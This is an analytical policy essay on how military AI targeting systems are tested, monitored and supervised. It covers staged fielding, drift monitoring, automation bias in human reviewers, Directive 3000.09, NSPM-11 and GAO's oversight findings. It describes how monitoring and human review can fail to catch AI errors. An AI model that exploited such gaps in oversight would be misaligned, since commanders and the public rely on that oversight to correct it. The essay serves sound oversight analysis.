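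Fielding in stages limits the harm an unknown fault can do. The system might first run in the background, with nobody acting on its output, then serve one unit, then several. By the zero-failure rule, 300 uses without a serious error support a claim that the serious error rate is at most one in 100, and 3,000 support one in 1,000, so each stage can provide the evidence for a larger one. A strike on an arsenal has no equivalent first stage, because destroying ten of 100 launchers as a trial would start the war and warn the crews of the other 90.

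After fielding, supervisors can monitor the system for signs of decline. Suppose they learn the positions of 20 launchers a month from another source and check whether the detector marked them. At its tested rate of 95 per cent, it would miss one on average, so they set an alarm for four or more misses. If a new kind of netting cuts the detection rate to 80 per cent, the alarm has a 59 per cent chance of going off in the first month and a 93 per cent chance within three. A false alarm would occur about once in 60 months. This monitoring protects a system in daily use reasonably well, but it can't protect a strike that is over in an hour.

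The Pentagon does not seem to monitor all its AI, even where it could. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that respondents for three of the ten were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs. Ten hand-picked cases do not represent the 378 that the department had reported by February, but the respondents were the people most likely to know the answer to this basic question.

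### What a human reviewer can catch

Officials usually answer doubts about AI targeting by pointing out that a person approves each target. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that this approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Richard and colleagues likewise argue against assuming that a system has human oversight just because an operator is present. They expect AI agents to make supervision harder because operators cannot predict an agent if they cannot see how it works or keep up with how it changes. But they did not assess methods for testing supervision, which requires experiments on people.

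Psychologists have run experiments for decades on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice over other evidence, including one's own observations. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid monitored the gauges less well than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to mention, and they followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted gauges they knew to be accurate. These results may not carry over to targeting officers, and an aid that is wrong less often could still produce better results overall. But the finding undermines the assumption that a person and a machine catch each other's errors independently.

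Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers behave in the same way, the tens of thousands who began using Maven in 2026 may be at the stage when people trust AI too readily.

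Time pressure adds to the problem. On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. A person was in charge throughout but had almost no way to find out that the software was wrong.

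Targeting staffs usually have more than a minute per target, though perhaps not much more. US forces struck 1,000 or so targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Twenty officers working 12 hours each would have about 14 minutes for each one. The number of officers who reviewed them is not public, and staffs had prepared many of the targets long before. In 14 minutes a reviewer can check that the coordinates match the picture, that the picture is recent and that the site is not on a no-strike list, but cannot establish that a building marked as a barracks is still a barracks. Spending an hour on each target would require 84 officers working the same 12 hours.

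Kane and Chaudhry worry that language models make officers more likely to defer, because the models present articulate recommendations with exact coordinates and a ranked list. A tired officer is more likely to ask whether a truck really is a launcher when the system only draws a yellow box around it than when it gives a fluent paragraph of reasons.

Testers can measure how much a reviewer adds. In a hypothetical trial, they slip 40 wrong targets into the queue without telling the reviewers, who catch 34 when they have 15 minutes for each target and 12 when they have one minute. Human review would therefore have its own operating envelope, and a commander who sped up the queue would be outside it. Approval rates give a cruder warning. If the software is known to have got 50 of 1,000 targets wrong and reviewers reject only ten, at least 40 wrong targets have been approved.

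Requiring reviewers to look at the picture and record their own opinion before they see the software's assessment should reduce the bias, though reviews would take longer. None of this helps much with a disarming strike, because reviewers see only the launchers the software has found. They may correctly approve all 98 on the list without ever seeing the two that are missing.

### The American rules in December 2026

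The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department reissued it in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares this wording with that of other allies. The policy also includes procedures to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area and allow someone to stop them, according to a letter from the US senator Gallego (2026) to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Senior officials have to review some weapons, but the department has said little about which ones (DefenseScoop, 2026).

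President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. No new version had become public by early December, so the 2023 text apparently still applies.

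The directive may not apply to a system that only marks launchers, because it covers weapon systems, and a program that writes reports does not fire anything. The CSIS paper calls for treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which it says would require a new definition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favors updating the existing definitions, but also calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a serious gap.

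The December 2024 text of Manual 5000.101, the Pentagon's rules for operational tests of AI, leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding good results). NSPM-11 does not mention the manual, though it orders the department to bring all relevant policies into line with the memorandum. Omitting these methods is a reasonable way to avoid writing bad rules, but the department has fielded the technology without waiting for good ones.

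The part of the Department of Defense manual that does apply requires testers to evaluate the consequences of possible errors and to continue testing while the system is in service. They must also consider how well people work with the system, including its accuracy, response time and the workload it can handle. A test of approval under time pressure would fit these rules well.

Congress has added some checks. Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 covers notifying Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The act also calls for a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A Senate committee approved more detailed rules on autonomous weapons in mid-2026, while the House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. The Arms Control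 Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the Senate draft's passage through Congress as uncertain.

### Thirty days to adopt a model

While revision of these rules was pending, the Pentagon sped up its adoption of AI. Its January 2026 AI strategy requires adoption of the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them. The board therefore cannot waive the operational test that the law requires before a major weapon goes into full production, but it could presumably waive much of Manual 5000.101, because a department manual is not a statute.

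The tests in the worked example could take longer than thirty days. If two reviewers each need two hours to trace the steps behind one agent report, 150 reports take 600 working hours, or nearly eight weeks for the pair. A larger team could finish in time, and AI could do some of the tracing, but someone would have to repeat the work whenever the department replaced the model, because the claims about the old agent would no longer apply.

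There are also fewer people to check the evidence. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. He said the office had redundant functions and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The office's director reports to Congress on the testing of major weapons and approves exceptions to Manual 5000.101.

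The shortage extends to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which oversees Responsible AI, the Pentagon's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. In *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, Oliverio (2026) reports GAO's findings that the division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the programme's 64 planned efforts were unfinished in April. A council meant to settle problems across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

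GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, recommends that the office define who does what on the council, set how often it meets and deal with the staffing problem. It also suggests that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier GAO recommendations on AI. These proposals are modest, since even a division of ten staff instead of three would be small for an organisation with 378 reported uses of AI, though the 2022 plan leaves most of the detailed work to the military services and agencies.

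NSPM-11 includes assurance as one of its four "pillars", alongside faster adoption. It requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing it. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum neither names an office responsible for assurance nor directs funding for it. That is mostly fair, although the White House did assign the test methods to the director of national intelligence and to the Pentagon through the head of the National Security Agency. It made a planned AI test range "subject to the availability of appropriations".

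The memorandum defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This standard is hard to meet because testers can try only a few such conditions, such as snow for a detector trained in dry weather. They cannot show that a system will cope with conditions nobody has specified, and a disarming strike would depend on the system doing so.

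### Whether delay costs more than haste

The administration argues that slow adoption also harms people. NSPM-11 blames earlier "undue bureaucracy" for keeping the best technology from American forces while competitors fielded their own with little regard for human oversight. It adds that AI can protect soldiers and make strikes more precise, which would spare civilians. If this is right, more people die the longer a better system is tested, because a worse one stays in use.

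A hypothetical example shows when the argument for fielding a system without further testing holds. The present method causes ten wrong strikes a month, and the new system is expected to cause six. Delaying it for six months of testing would therefore result in 24 additional wrong strikes. But suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the new system has an undiscovered fault and would cause 20 a month. Fielding it now would then cause an average of 10.2 a month, slightly more than the present method. If a test could reveal the fault, the military would field the system only when it was sound, and the average after testing would be 7.2.

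With a 5 per cent chance of the fault, fielding at once gives 6.7 wrong strikes a month and testing first gives 6.2. A month of testing leads to 3.3 extra wrong strikes while the old method stays in use, and the lower rate takes almost seven months to make up for them. The department would be right to field the system at once if it planned to replace it sooner than that, or if supervisors could spot the fault quickly in use and withdraw the system. Both conditions hold for plenty of software that sorts documents or schedules aircraft, but they are less likely to hold for target selection, where an error may go unnoticed until someone investigates a strike.

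Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers should have been removed, but argue that rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those rates are out of date because the models have changed a great deal, but the wide spread is a good reason to test each model on the job it will do. They also point out that in May the Pentagon went from one authorised supplier of leading models on its most secret networks to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate the models.

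According to GAO, the department's own 2022 plan also said that trustworthy AI would overcome hesitancy and so speed adoption. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". This view somewhat overstates how compatible responsibility and speed are, since an eight-week test delays a system by eight weeks. Maven's rapid spread also suggests that users will adopt a helpful tool whether or not anyone has identified when it fails.

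The argument from delay also fails for a disarming strike, but for a different reason. It assumes that a better system would prevent errors month after month, until the benefits outweighed the risk of using it early. A first strike has no later months in which those benefits could make up for a failure. The remaining argument for early use is the fear that a rival will get such a system first, but that fear is at least as much a reason to protect one's own launchers as to trust an unproven list of the rival's launchers.

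### Britain and the United Nations

Britain's phrase for human control, "context-appropriate human involvement", likewise leaves the amount to judgement. The Ministry of Defence, as cited by Richard and colleagues, describes testing as the disciplined collection of evidence to understand systems, improve them and assure that they are safe and fit for purpose, which is close to the idea behind an assurance case. British forces have long used such cases for aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe already. People could easily make the same assumption about an AI system after a year of good reports.

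International rules are further off. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The drafters must decide whether "autonomous weapons" includes software that only recommends targets. If it does not, a system that lists every launcher in a country would not be covered if a person gave the order to fire.
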